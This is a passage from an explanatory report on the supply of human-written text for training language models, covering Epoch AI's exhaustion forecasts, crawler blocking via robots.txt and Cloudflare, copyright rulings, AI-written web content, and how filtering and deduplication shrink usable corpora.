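| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.2T | 16T | 5 |
| GLM-4.5 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.8T | 23T | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 5.7T | 33T | 6 |

Llama 3.1 405B, the dense model that Meta sized to be near its optimum, trained on close to the amount of text the rule predicts. The others are mixtures of experts, and they trained on four to nine times the predicted amount. Villalobos's team expected models near the frontier of compute to be only modestly overtrained, because overtraining takes a lot of extra compute. Mixtures of experts have greatly reduced that extra compute.

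This weakens the link between the exhaustion date and any particular level of compute. A model with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters could train on 400 trillion tokens with about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, around three times what Llama 3.1 405B took and about 1/400 of the forecast's 5 × 10²⁸. A shortage of compute alone therefore doesn't explain why large companies had not used the whole effective stock by 2026. They may have found that the extra tokens were not worth the cost, or found less good text than the estimate assumes.

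The disclosed figures aren't enough to tell which, partly because the companies with the most compute don't publish their token counts. Epoch AI's list includes one very large figure, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but OpenAI did not disclose a count for that model. The figure looks as if someone worked backward from an estimate of the model's compute, so it should not count as evidence that a developer has found 150 trillion tokens of good text.

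If the largest text corpora in 2026 contain 36 trillion tokens, they would have to more than triple each year to reach 400 trillion by 2028. Growing 2.4 times a year, they would reach it around 2029, still well within the forecast's original interval. The forecast depended on existing trends continuing, so a pause in dataset growth changes the date but is not evidence that the stock of text is larger or smaller.

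### How Epoch AI has changed its estimate

The 2022 version of the paper predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. It estimated the supply at about 10 trillion tokens, counting a roughly even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text can work better than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models can train on the same text several times raised it by another factor of 2 to 5. These changes in what counts as usable text pushed the predicted date back four years. The 2022 forecast of demand was fairly accurate, as Llama 3 passed 10 trillion training tokens in April 2024.

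Epoch AI's later *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024) used the raw 500 trillion tokens of the indexed web. It calculated that a compute-optimal run on all of that text would need up to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which training runs would reach in about five years if compute grew fourfold a year. Its date of 2029 is close to the earlier forecast because that forecast's quality cut and repetition multiplier nearly cancel.

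In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, estimated that training datasets grow 2.7-fold a year and that the stock is 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI concluded that frontier runs could use all public human-written text before 2030, especially if developers overtrain. It did not expect data in general to run out, because images, video and model-written text could make up the difference. Epoch AI's dataset page gives a higher growth rate of 3.7-fold a year. Starting from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, the effective stock would last until early 2028 at the lower rate, but only until late 2026 or early 2027 at the higher one. Doubling the stock would move the date by less than this difference of about a year.

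The 2025 analysis also suggests that datasets might grow more slowly because reinforcement learning needs little human text for the compute it uses. By one estimate, DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model trained on tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and generated trillions of tokens attempting to solve them. As developers move compute toward this kind of training, they can keep spending more without enlarging their pretraining corpora at the old rate.

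Epoch AI does not appear to have updated its estimate of how much public text exists since 2024. Its overview page, *AI scaling*, lists work on chips, data centers and inference from April to November 2026, but no new estimate of the text stock.

### "Peak data"

The shortage of text got its best-known name, "peak data", from Ilya Sutskever's December 2024 talk on the end of pretraining at the NeurIPS machine learning conference. In the transcript from CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, he calls data "the fossil fuel of AI" and concludes that "we've hit peak data and there'll be no more". Low (2024), in a repost of The Verge's report on the talk, adds that Sutskever thought existing data could still take AI further, so he was not claiming that models had stopped improving with more text.

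People keep writing, and the web probably grows by a few percent a year, so Sutskever's claim that "there'll be no more" is wrong if taken literally. But compute grows four- or fivefold a year, and the claim that the supply of text cannot keep up with it is well supported. The comparison with oil fits less well, because a training run leaves the text intact for the next one. The Decoder suggested that Sutskever had a different limit in mind, since copying a file does not add to the knowledge in it.

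Sutskever might also have meant that the leading companies had already trained on all the text worth using, but the public numbers don't support that. The largest disclosed corpus at the time was Qwen2.5's 18 trillion tokens, or 9% to 36% of the 50 to 200 trillion that the Epoch AI figures imply. Villalobos's team inferred from compute estimates that GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra had each trained on about 13 trillion. Sutskever had worked at OpenAI until earlier that year and may have known of larger collections, or of reasons to think the usable stock was smaller, but he gave no figures in the passage.

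Elon Musk went further in January 2025. According to TRT World, he said in a livestream on X that AI training had "exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge", and had done so "basically last year". He thought companies would have to turn to text written by models. Musk owns an AI company, xAI, so he has some insight into what text developers can find, but also an interest in how the public sees the AI race.

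Musk's claim can't be right as a statement about text. Eighteen trillion tokens was about 3.5% of the raw indexed web and well under 1% of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole web, and no company has access to most of the private part. The claim is more defensible if "human knowledge" means books, scientific papers, encyclopedias and the better web pages. In 2022, Epoch AI estimated that there were 10 trillion high-quality tokens and predicted that they would run out in 2024, the year Musk named. He may also have meant that xAI had used everything it had collected and judged worth keeping. Knowledge can also run out before text does, because the thousandth page about a well-known event adds very little to the first hundred.

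Andrew Duncan, director of foundational AI at the Alan Turing Institute, connected Musk's remark to a recent academic paper suggesting that public data could run out by 2026. If this was the Epoch AI paper, 2026 was the early end of its interval, two years before the median. Musk's date was 2024, so even the early end did not support it.

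## Which text developers may collect

Epoch AI's estimate of 510 trillion tokens covers the pages that Google lists. AI developers can collect only part of that text, because many sites admit search engines but block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that visit and copy web pages. Developers may be legally allowed to train on only part of what they collect, and courts are still deciding how much. For example, a crawler can reach only the newspaper articles outside a paywall, and the publisher may sue a developer that trains on those.

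### How a site refuses a crawler

Site owners usually restrict crawlers with robots.txt, a text file in use since the 1990s. It names crawlers and lists the parts of the site that each one should avoid. A newspaper can admit Googlebot, which collects pages for Google's search engine, and exclude GPTBot, which collects training text for OpenAI. Nothing forces a crawler to comply. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the file. Other companies have ignored it. According to *terms.txt* (2026), the internet company Cloudflare documented in August 2025 that Perplexity, an AI search company, was using undeclared crawlers to fetch pages from sites that had excluded its declared one.

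Terms of service are a legal agreement between a site and its visitors. They can forbid AI training in plain language, which robots.txt can't do, and they may give the site's owner grounds to sue. Most crawlers ignore these terms.

A site's network provider can block crawlers that the site refuses. Cloudflare handles the traffic of more than 20% of web domains and can reject a crawler's request before it reaches the site. This works without the crawler operator's cooperation, as long as Cloudflare recognizes the crawler. A paywall or login page also keeps out crawlers that have no account.

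Site owners often make mistakes with robots.txt, because they have to name every crawler they want to exclude. In one audit, 4.5% of sites excluded crawler names that Anthropic says are not its own but allowed its real crawler, ClaudeBot.

### The Data Provenance Initiative's audit

That audit is the best-known measurement of refusals. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), by a research group called the Data Provenance Initiative, examined about 14,000 web domains behind three open training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, all derived from Common Crawl. One sample combined the 2,000 domains that supply the most tokens to each corpus, for a total of 3,950 domains after removing overlaps. The other was 10,000 domains picked at random from the 10 million that appear in all three. The team then used the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages to recover monthly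 copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

A token counted as restricted if its site's robots.txt file barred at least one of seven organizations (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive) from the entire site. About 1% of tokens in the three corpora were restricted in mid-2023 and 5% to 7% in April 2024. On the largest domains, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. On large news sites, it rose from 3% to nearly 45%. The increase began right after OpenAI and Google introduced separate crawler names for AI training, which site owners could then block by name.

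Terms of service restricted far more text, between 45% and 55% of tokens in the three corpora. These estimates are much less precise; the team's figure for RefinedWeb is 53%, plus or minus 30 percentage points.

The robots.txt figures overstate what any one developer lost, because a site that barred only OpenAI counted as restricted. On C4's largest domains, owners had barred OpenAI from 25.9% of tokens, Common Crawl from 13.3% and Meta from 4.1%. The Common Crawl figure probably matters most for supply, because so many training sets draw on its archive.

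In Epoch AI's forecast, training sets grow by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, the date when training would use all public text moves forward by only about a month if developers obey just robots.txt, which removes 7% of the stock. Obeying terms of service as well would remove about half the stock and move the date forward by about nine months. These estimates hold only if restricted text is no better than the rest, which is doubtful. News sites, encyclopedias and forums make up most of the largest domains, and a quarter of those domains have a paywall, compared with 1.6% of the random sample.

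### Restrictions since the audit

Longpre and colleagues forecast that robots.txt files would restrict another 2% to 4% of all tokens by April 2025. No later study has repeated their measurement, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected robots.txt files in September 2025 from the million sites that Chrome users visit most. Of these sites, 10.6% barred GPTBot completely and 9.5% barred Common Crawl. Among the thousand most popular sites, 25.2% barred GPTBot. Because these figures count sites and the 2024 audit counted tokens, comparing them doesn't show how fast restrictions have grown.

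Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also measured how much text a crawler could no longer collect. They used FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational English pages from Common Crawl that includes each page's address. By August 2025, websites had barred Common Crawl from pages that supplied over 20% of the tokens it collected before 2024. Losing a fifth of the stock would make Epoch AI's date about three months earlier. But developers still have the old copies, and anyone can download Common Crawl's earlier snapshots. Blocking therefore mainly prevents developers from collecting new pages and updates, which hurts those that want current text more than those that only want a larger corpus.

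The text that remains open has not become measurably less educational. Before 2022, 8.3% of tokens in the larger FineWeb collection passed the classifier that selects FineWeb-Edu pages, and 9.7% have passed since. The classifier rates how educational a page is but does not check its accuracy. In a set of 3,668 news outlets, 55.4% of those that an independent rating site considers highly factual barred GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those it considers unreliable. The share of FineWeb tokens from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 release. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports a similar difference in the use of robots.txt in general. Of the working sites it checked, 96.4% of reputable news sites had a valid file, compared with 73.8% of misinformation sites.

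Cloudflare has made it easier for sites to refuse AI crawlers. In July 2025, it began blocking them by default for new customers (Search Engine Roundtable, *Cloudflare To Block AI Crawlers By Default & Pay Per Crawl Model*, 2025) and let existing customers block them with one click. It also introduced Pay Per Crawl, which lets a site charge AI companies for access. Cloudflare reports that GPTBot reached 28.97% of the sites Cloudflare protects, down from 35.46% a year earlier, while more customers were blocking it. The share fell even though GPTBot sent many more requests over that year.

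*Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker, July 2026) announced new Cloudflare defaults for September 15. For new domains, Cloudflare would block training crawlers on pages that show advertisements but still admit search crawlers. Customers who had already chosen to block training would also block crawlers that combine training with search, including Googlebot and Bing's crawler, unless they opted out. According to *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up*, Cloudflare's data attributes 51.8% of crawling to model training, 36.6% to mixed purposes and 8.6% to search. A small site that blocks a mixed crawler risks disappearing from search results, so many owners will probably opt out. Pay Per Crawl could reopen some of the blocked pages to developers willing to pay.

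### Books and news in court

The main legal question in the United States is whether training on copyrighted text is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. No ruling has settled the question for language models.

The clearest ruling on books favored developers that pay for their copies. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train on the books of three authors who had sued it and could scan printed books it had bought. He did not excuse the millions of copies it had downloaded from pirate sites (KIOS, *In a first-of-its-kind decision, an AI company wins a copyright infringement lawsuit*, 2025). Anthropic settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion. The settlement, which a judge approved in July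 2026, covers about 482,000 books at roughly $3,000 each and does not license future training (National Law Review, *AI vs. Authors Update*, 2026).

If the average book has 100,000 words, these 482,000 books contain about 60 billion tokens, or 0.4% of Llama 3's corpus. A trillion tokens would require eight million books, which would cost $24 billion at $3,000 a book. Buying copies at $20 each would cost $160 million, plus the cost of scanning. The ruling therefore limits where developers get books more than how many they can use.

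Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided in Meta's favor in a suit by thirteen authors over its Llama models. He found that they had offered no meaningful evidence that AI-written books would flood their market. But he wrote that copying books to train models will often be illegal, so companies will generally need to pay, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Later plaintiffs with better evidence could win.

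In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled for Thomson Reuters against ROSS, a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on summaries from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. According to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, the court found that the copying harmed a growing market for licensing the summaries as training data. If other courts adopt this reasoning, each new license will help publishers show that such a market exists. Chhabria, by contrast, had rejected the authors' claim that Meta's training cost them licensing income. The appeals court also distinguished ROSS's tool from models that generate text, so its ruling does not decide the chatbot cases.

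The largest pending case over news combines twelve lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including one by The New York Times. OpenAI asked the court in September 2026 to rule that training on news articles is fair use, and the judge had not ruled by early November. The publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). At 1,000 tokens each, these works would contain about 11 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of Llama 3's corpus. The ruling matters because the same reasoning could apply to most of the web, where nearly every page is copyrighted.

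A court ruling for or against AI training could reduce the supply of text. A ruling against training would reduce the text developers may lawfully use, and the Wikimedia Foundation's *Why Wikimedia Is Speaking Up in a Major AI Copyright Case* (2026) argues that such a ruling would leave training to the largest companies, which can afford to pay for content. A ruling that allowed every use would encourage publishers to lock away more of their work, leaving developers less text to crawl.

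Other suits are still open. In December 2026, a US appeals court revived a case against OpenAI by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet (Patton, 2026, *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*). The Court of Appeal for Ontario let a suit by Canada's largest news organizations go ahead. The organizations allege breach of contract as well as copyright infringement (Oyen Wiggs Green & Mutala, 2026, *Goliath v. Goliath*). If the contract claim rests on the sites' terms of use, a win could make enforceable the terms that crawlers now ignore.

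Licenses mostly change which developer can use existing text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, The Times, Bild, the Washington Post and Le Monde allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked others. They attribute this to licensing agreements. The agreements add no tokens to the total because the articles already existed, but they let OpenAI collect text that its competitors can't.

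News sites supply 12% to 23% of the tokens in the three corpora that Longpre and colleagues audited. If developers lost all of that text, Epoch AI's projected date for running out of text would come less than four months earlier. The greater harm would be losing much of the web's current information, which news sites provide.

### AI-written pages in new crawls

A new crawl of the web adds less human writing than its page count suggests, partly because many pages contain little text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) covers the 71 crawls that Common Crawl published between January 2019 and August 2026. Only 58% of their 194.9 billion page captures yielded at least 500 characters of clean text. These captures include repeat visits to the same page.

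Another reason is that AI now writes many new web pages. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) measured this with the largest published sample, 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. The researchers ran every page through Open Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote or heavily edited a text.

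Two other groups have made similar estimates. The marketing firm Graphite ran a different detector, Surfer, on 65,000 web articles, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Researchers at Stanford University and Imperial College London studied new websites in the Internet Archive, Mahasenan (2026) reported in *35 Percent of the Web is AI generated Now, Stanford-Imperial Study Finds*.

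| Measurement | What the researchers sampled | Share written or assisted by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, July 2026 | All crawled English pages | About 10% |
| Pew Research Center, July 2026 | Pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release | More than a third |
| Graphite, November 2024 to 2025 | Newly published articles | About half |
| Stanford and Imperial College, mid-2025 | Newly published websites | 35% |

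The first figure is the lowest because most pages on the web are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Graphite's figure is the highest, perhaps because Graphite looked only at articles, which are easy to mass-produce with AI. The samples and detectors differ too much to show which figure is most accurate.

Detectors also make mistakes. In January 2021, when very few people were publishing AI text, Pew's detector flagged 1.09% of pages on .com domains and 0.41% on .gov domains, so these shares roughly measure its false alarms. In 2026 it flagged about 10% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The increase on commercial sites is therefore real, while the share on university and government sites has barely changed.

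Epoch AI's figures imply that the web gains about 25 trillion tokens a year. If AI wrote 35% of that, people would add about 16 trillion, of which 2 to 6.5 trillion might be good enough for training. This is a rough estimate, because the studies count pages or articles, not tokens. AI-written pages slow the growth of human text but don't reduce the older stock, which developers can collect from crawls made before 2023. Developers may still want to train on some AI-written pages, which could help or harm a model.

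### Closed platforms, private messages and paid writers

A developer that needs more human writing could look outside the open web. Much of what people write is on social media behind logins or in private messages. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that each of these sources contains on the order of a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens.

For social media, the team multiplied the number of users by how much they post. This gave about 100 trillion tokens for Facebook, 17 trillion for Twitter and 8 trillion for Instagram. To account for smaller platforms, the team divided each total by the platform's share of web traffic. It did a similar calculation for Reddit and took the geometric mean of the four estimates, which was 760 trillion tokens. The four estimates range from 140 to 3,000 trillion, and the team considers them accurate only to within a factor of ten.

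The team based its messaging estimate on the 100 billion messages a day that Meta's apps were handling in 2020. At 4.5 tokens each, that is 165 trillion tokens a year, or over a quadrillion after several years. The team took 4.5 tokens from an average of 5.66 words per message, but a token is about 0.8 of a word, so the figure should be about 7 tokens per message, or 260 trillion a year. Email might add another 625 trillion tokens a year, if one in ten emails is unique and the average email has 50 words.

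Adding social media and messages to the indexed web gives about 3 quadrillion tokens and delays the date when text runs out by about a year and a half. The delay is short because training sets grow quickly. The usable amount is probably much smaller than the total.

Privacy is the most serious objection. People wrote these messages without expecting a company to train on them, and a model can repeat parts of its training text to strangers. The team calls using the messages a grave violation of privacy that would probably lead to lawsuits. Quality is another problem, because a message of five or six words gives a model very little context to learn from. The team also expects social media posts to be worse than ordinary web pages.

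The text is also split among rival companies, so no single developer could train on all of it. Meta is in the best position because it owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, but it used no data from its own users for Llama 3. Epoch AI estimates that posts on Facebook and Instagram total about 108 trillion tokens. Keeping 10% to 40% of that, the share Epoch AI assumed for web pages, would leave 11 to 43 trillion, or 0.7 to 3 times Llama 3's corpus.

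Paying people to write avoids the privacy and copyright problems, but it is too slow and expensive to replace the web. The team estimated that ten million paid writers could produce 70 trillion words a year, but it assumed that they type nonstop for eight hours a day, every day of the year. If each writer finished a more realistic 2,000 words a day for 250 days, they would produce 5 trillion words, or about 6 trillion tokens, which is less than half of Llama 3's corpus. Paid writing makes more sense for small amounts of text that the web lacks, such as worked solutions by specialists.

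### Images and video

Models can also train on images and video, which developers convert into tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the world's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion text tokens and its videos to about 1,350 trillion. For images, they multiplied the number of photographs people take in ten years by about 30 tokens per image. They chose a value between two figures: one study had found that an image contains at least as much information as three tokens of text, and image models often use hundreds of tokens per image.

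Most of those photographs never appear in public, so the image estimate is closer to an upper limit than to an amount a developer could collect. The video estimate doesn't match the paper's own assumptions. People upload about a trillion seconds of video to YouTube each year, and the paper counts each second as one image, or 30 tokens. Ten years of uploads would come to 300 trillion tokens, but the paper gives 100 trillion. It then divides by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic to get a total. Starting from 300 trillion would put that total at over 4,000 trillion, about three times the published figure.

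The team also suggests that most of the useful information in a video may be in the speech. Even if someone were talking throughout every video at 100 to 160 words a minute, ten years of YouTube would contain at most 20 to 35 trillion tokens of speech. This is similar to the largest text corpora of 2026, but much of it would be casual conversation or repeated material.

Images and videos raise the same copyright questions as text, and they often show people who never agreed to appear in a training set. Sites with video are also harder to crawl. Longpre and colleagues' audit found video on 59% of the largest domains, compared with 19% of the random sample. The largest domains were also much more likely to bar crawlers.

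Even if developers could collect all images and video, these would make up for a shortage of text only if they improved a model's performance on text. The evidence that they would is thin. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Aghajanyan and colleagues, which found that text and some other kinds of data help each other when a model trains on an even mix of the two. The study doesn't show what happens when images and video greatly outnumber text, as they would if a developer kept adding them to a corpus after the text ran out. Astronomy and genomics may offer about a million trillion tokens, but this data is extremely repetitive and noisy, and Villalobos and colleagues could not tell how much it would help a model with language.

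## What counts as high-quality text, and how much is left after filtering

Developers train on only a small part of the text that crawlers collect, and they usually describe that part as high quality. In practice, they judge quality by the text's effect on a model, not by a property they could check page by page. One collection is better than another if a model trained on it scores higher on the tests that matter to the developer. The 2025 essay *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* defines high quality as alignment with the tasks people want models to perform, and adds that a cynic would say alignment with the benchmarks.

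Under this definition, a page's quality depends on which tests are used. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from the company Essential AI, trained a model with 2.3 billion parameters on 320 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, a strictly filtered collection of general web pages, then trained copies of it on 80 billion more tokens from different collections. The copy trained on more DCLM-Baseline solved 4.8% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, while the copy trained on FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, solved 26.4%. Models trained on DCLM-Baseline do well on general tests, but its documentation says it is not meant for code or mathematics.

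Text on a particular subject can be scarce. Essential AI labeled 23.6 billion web documents by subject and found 116 million on mathematics, or about 0.5%. At the collection's average of about 1,000 tokens per document, that is roughly 120 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of Llama 3's corpus.

Quality also depends on the size of the model and on how many tokens the developer can afford to train on.

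### From web pages to training text

Web text goes through several steps before a model trains on it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) measured how much text is left after filtering for one dataset, DCLM-Baseline.

The first step is extraction, in which a program is meant to keep the article from each web page's code and drop the menus, buttons and advertisements. A general-purpose extractor can garble formulas, so billions of pages were extracted again for FineMath with a program designed for mathematics. For DCLM-Baseline, extracting text from all of Common Crawl's pages before 2023 left 240 trillion tokens.

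Next, the developers apply a language filter, which drops documents whose estimated likelihood of being English is below a threshold. They also apply simple rules. A repetition filter removes documents in which too many lines, paragraphs or phrases recur, and another rule requires at least two common English words, such as "the" or "and". Finally, they remove duplicates and run a quality classifier. Mohri and colleagues applied these filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from the pool. The last column of the table gives estimates for the whole pool based on their percentages.

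| Filter | Share of tokens left | Equivalent in the full pool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 240T |
| English filter alone | 28.2% | 68T |
| Repetition filter alone | 45.3% | 109T |
| Common-word filter alone | 50.4% | 121T |
| These and similar rules together | 13% | 31T |
| The same rules, deduplication and the quality classifier | 2.1% | 5T |

The English filter removes the most text. It drops the 72% that is in other languages, which has little to do with quality. Many pages also fail several rules at once, because the first three rules would leave about 6% of the text if they worked independently, but all the rules together leave 13%.

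The published DCLM-Baseline has 3.6 to 3.8 trillion tokens instead of 5 trillion. Duplicates probably explain part of the difference, since a small sample rarely contains two copies of the same page, while the full pool contains many.

The classifier in the last step learns from examples of good text. DCLM's developers used instruction-style text and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, then kept the top-scoring 10% of the remaining documents. FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned from a language model's ratings. Such a classifier measures how closely a page resembles its examples, which is only a stand-in for how much the page would improve a model. Saada and colleagues, cited by Mohri and colleagues, found that filtering this way can raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss on high-quality text.

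### One archive, many sizes

Developers who start from Common Crawl end up with very different amounts of text, depending on which filters they use and how they handle duplicates. All the collections in the table come from Common Crawl.

| Collection | Tokens | Removal of duplicates | Selection for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential-Web | 24T | Yes | Labels only, so users choose their own filters |
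| FineWeb | 15T | Within each crawl | Simple rules |
| GneissWeb | about 10T | Within each crawl, plus repeated passages | Rules and several classifiers |
| Olmo 3's web text | about 9T | Yes | Simple rules |
| FineWeb-Edu, looser cutoff | 5.4T | Within each crawl | Educational rating |
| Nemotron-CC, web text only | 4.4T | Across crawls | Several classifiers |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.6T to 3.8T | Across the collection | Top 10% by classifier |
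| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3T | Within each crawl | Stricter educational rating |

The figure for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is converted from 36.5 trillion bytes at four bytes per token. Its developers then assembled a training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, which also includes academic papers and code.

The size of FineWeb-Edu depends on where its developers set the rating cutoff, and there is no clear point in the ratings where good text ends. The looser version keeps 36% of FineWeb and the stricter one about 9%, which is close to Epoch AI's range of 10% to 40% for the usable share of deduplicated web text.

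Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) at IBM decided in advance to keep about 10 trillion tokens in *GneissWeb*. They wanted that much text for a long first stage of pretraining that would cover as many subjects as possible, before a shorter stage on better text. Of the filter combinations they tested, they kept the one that gave the best scores while retaining at least 10 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. They set separate readability limits for subjects such as science and medicine, because good pages on those subjects are harder to read and a single limit would remove too many of them.

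### Copies across crawls

Common Crawl publishes a new snapshot of the web every month or two and often revisits the same pages. Essential AI puts the archive at more than 250 billion pages, while Epoch AI counted 75 billion distinct addresses, so each address appears more than three times on average.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, measured how much of the text consists of copies. They started with 15 trillion tokens of English text, which came from 96 snapshots between 2013 and 2024 and had been through basic processing. They then ran fuzzy deduplication, which removes near-identical documents as well as exact copies, across all the snapshots at once. This left 3.7 trillion tokens, about a quarter of the text.

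FineWeb is the same size, and its developers removed near-copies only within each snapshot. If it contains copies at a similar rate, its 15 trillion tokens hold about 4 trillion tokens of distinct text. The difference is about two doublings, which is large on a curve where each doubling brings the same gain. If the copies added nothing to training, the Chinchilla law would predict a loss for an 8B model 0.02 to 0.04 higher than for 15 trillion distinct tokens, depending on the constants.

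The result also affects the estimate of how much text is left. English makes up about 28% of the tokens in DCLM's pool. If other languages have the same proportion of copies and poor text as English, Common Crawl would hold about 13 trillion usable tokens in all languages, the low end of the 13 to 52 trillion that Epoch AI's assumptions imply. Developers who report using 30 trillion tokens or more are therefore probably using other sources, text written by models, copies, or a mixture of these.

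But two of the measurements are hard to reconcile. Liu's team had 3.7 trillion tokens before applying a quality classifier, while DCLM's developers had about as many after keeping only the top 10% of documents. DCLM used its own extraction program, and teams also differ in how similar two pages must be to count as copies. Without those details, knowing that a corpus has been deduplicated is little help in judging how much different text it contains.

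Some teams deliberately keep copies of the same page from different crawls. A page that appears in many crawls has stayed online for years, and such pages tend to be better than short-lived ones. Keeping only one copy of each page gives short-lived pages a larger share of the remaining text. Hugging Face, which built FineWeb, found that deduplicating across crawls barely improved its models. In one old crawl, the text left after deduplication was worse than the text removed.

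TxT360 removed near-copies across all its sources, which left about 5 trillion tokens, and then repeated selected parts until the collection had more than 15 trillion. This raised the scores of models trained on it. The total is similar to FineWeb's, but only about a third of it is distinct text.

### When a strict filter helps

Filtering can raise the share of useful text in a training corpus, but it cannot add useful text. Subramanyam and colleagues proposed a scaling law that shows when a higher share helps. They tested it in 63 language-model runs on 100 million to 10 billion tokens, replacing half the tokens with random ones in up to half of the documents. The fitted exponents were 0.396 for the number of tokens (D) and 0.401 for the share of undamaged documents (Q).

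The exponents on D, the total number of tokens, and Q, the share of documents left undamaged, are almost equal, so the data term depends on D × Q, the number of tokens in undamaged documents. A corpus of 10 billion tokens with half its documents damaged was worth about as much as 5 billion clean tokens. The damaged half added almost nothing, but it did no harm beyond the compute it used. The team instead takes the low exponent on Q as a sign that the amount of effective text falls more slowly than quality does.

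Suppose a developer has enough compute to train on 5 billion tokens from that corpus. Without a filter, only 2.5 billion of those tokens would be clean, compared with all 5 billion with a perfect filter. If the developer can train on all 10 billion, the perfect filter saves compute but no longer improves the model. Real filters also remove some useful text, so in that case they can make the model worse.

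The table shows roughly when a developer would run out of text under each filter. The estimates are for a dense model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, with a single pass through the text. They are calculated from DCLM's pool and don't account for duplicates in the more loosely filtered collections.

| Filter on the pool | Tokens | Largest model | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8T | 190B | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
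| Simple rules | 31T | 1.6T | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| English filter only | 68T | 3.4T | 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| None | 240T | 12T | 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

Overtraining sharply lowers these limits. At Llama 3 8B's ratio of about 1,900 tokens per parameter, DCLM-Baseline has enough text for a model of only 2 billion parameters.

Experiments with small models favor strict filters because they rarely use more than a small part of the text that remains after filtering. Emami Gohari and colleagues compared collections by training a 1.4B model on 350 billion tokens from each. GneissWeb beat FineWeb by an average of 2.73 points over 11 benchmarks, and it also did better with 3B and 7B models. Because 350 billion tokens is only about 3.5% of GneissWeb, the comparison measures the benefit of better text but not the effect of losing the 5 trillion tokens the filters removed.

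Liu and colleagues measured how the best choice changes with size and budget. They ranked documents by the average score of two classifiers and divided them into six groups, from the top 5% to the bottom 20%. They trained nine models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters on three different mixes, then fitted a law for the "information" a model gets from its text:

info = Σ f_d × M_d × g_d

M_d is the number of distinct tokens in group d, and f_d is the value of each one. The factor g_d grows with model size and with the number of times the model reads the group. The fitted value is f_d = e^(−0.922d), with d = 0 for the best group. Each step down multiplies a token's value by about 0.4, so a new token from the fifth group is worth about one fortieth of a new token from the first. Loss falls as a power of the information.

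The fitted law lets the team search for the best mix without training a model on each candidate. The table gives some results for a source of 500 billion tokens.

| Model | Training tokens | From the top 5% | From the next 15% | From the next 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2B | 300B | 76% | 23% | 1% |
| 1.2B | 1,000B | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| 7B | 300B | 55% | 44% | under 1% |
| 7B | 1,000B | 40% | 39% | 21% |

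The 1.2B model uses almost nothing outside the top 20% of the source. The 7B model with the largest budget also draws heavily on the group below, which doubles the text worth keeping from 100 billion to 200 billion tokens. A developer who chose a filter by testing it on the 1.2B model would discard half the text that the 7B model needs.

The law's predictions for new mixes and larger models were off by 0.15% on average, in runs of up to 7B parameters and 425 billion tokens. It was less good at ranking recipes, with a correlation of 0.76 between predicted and measured loss across 25 new mixes for a 1.2B model. The team confirmed a mix found by search only for a 2.5B model, and the last row of the table goes beyond the team's largest run. The law was also fitted to mixes that left out the worst 20% of documents, so it can't predict whether a larger model could use them.

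### Training on everything

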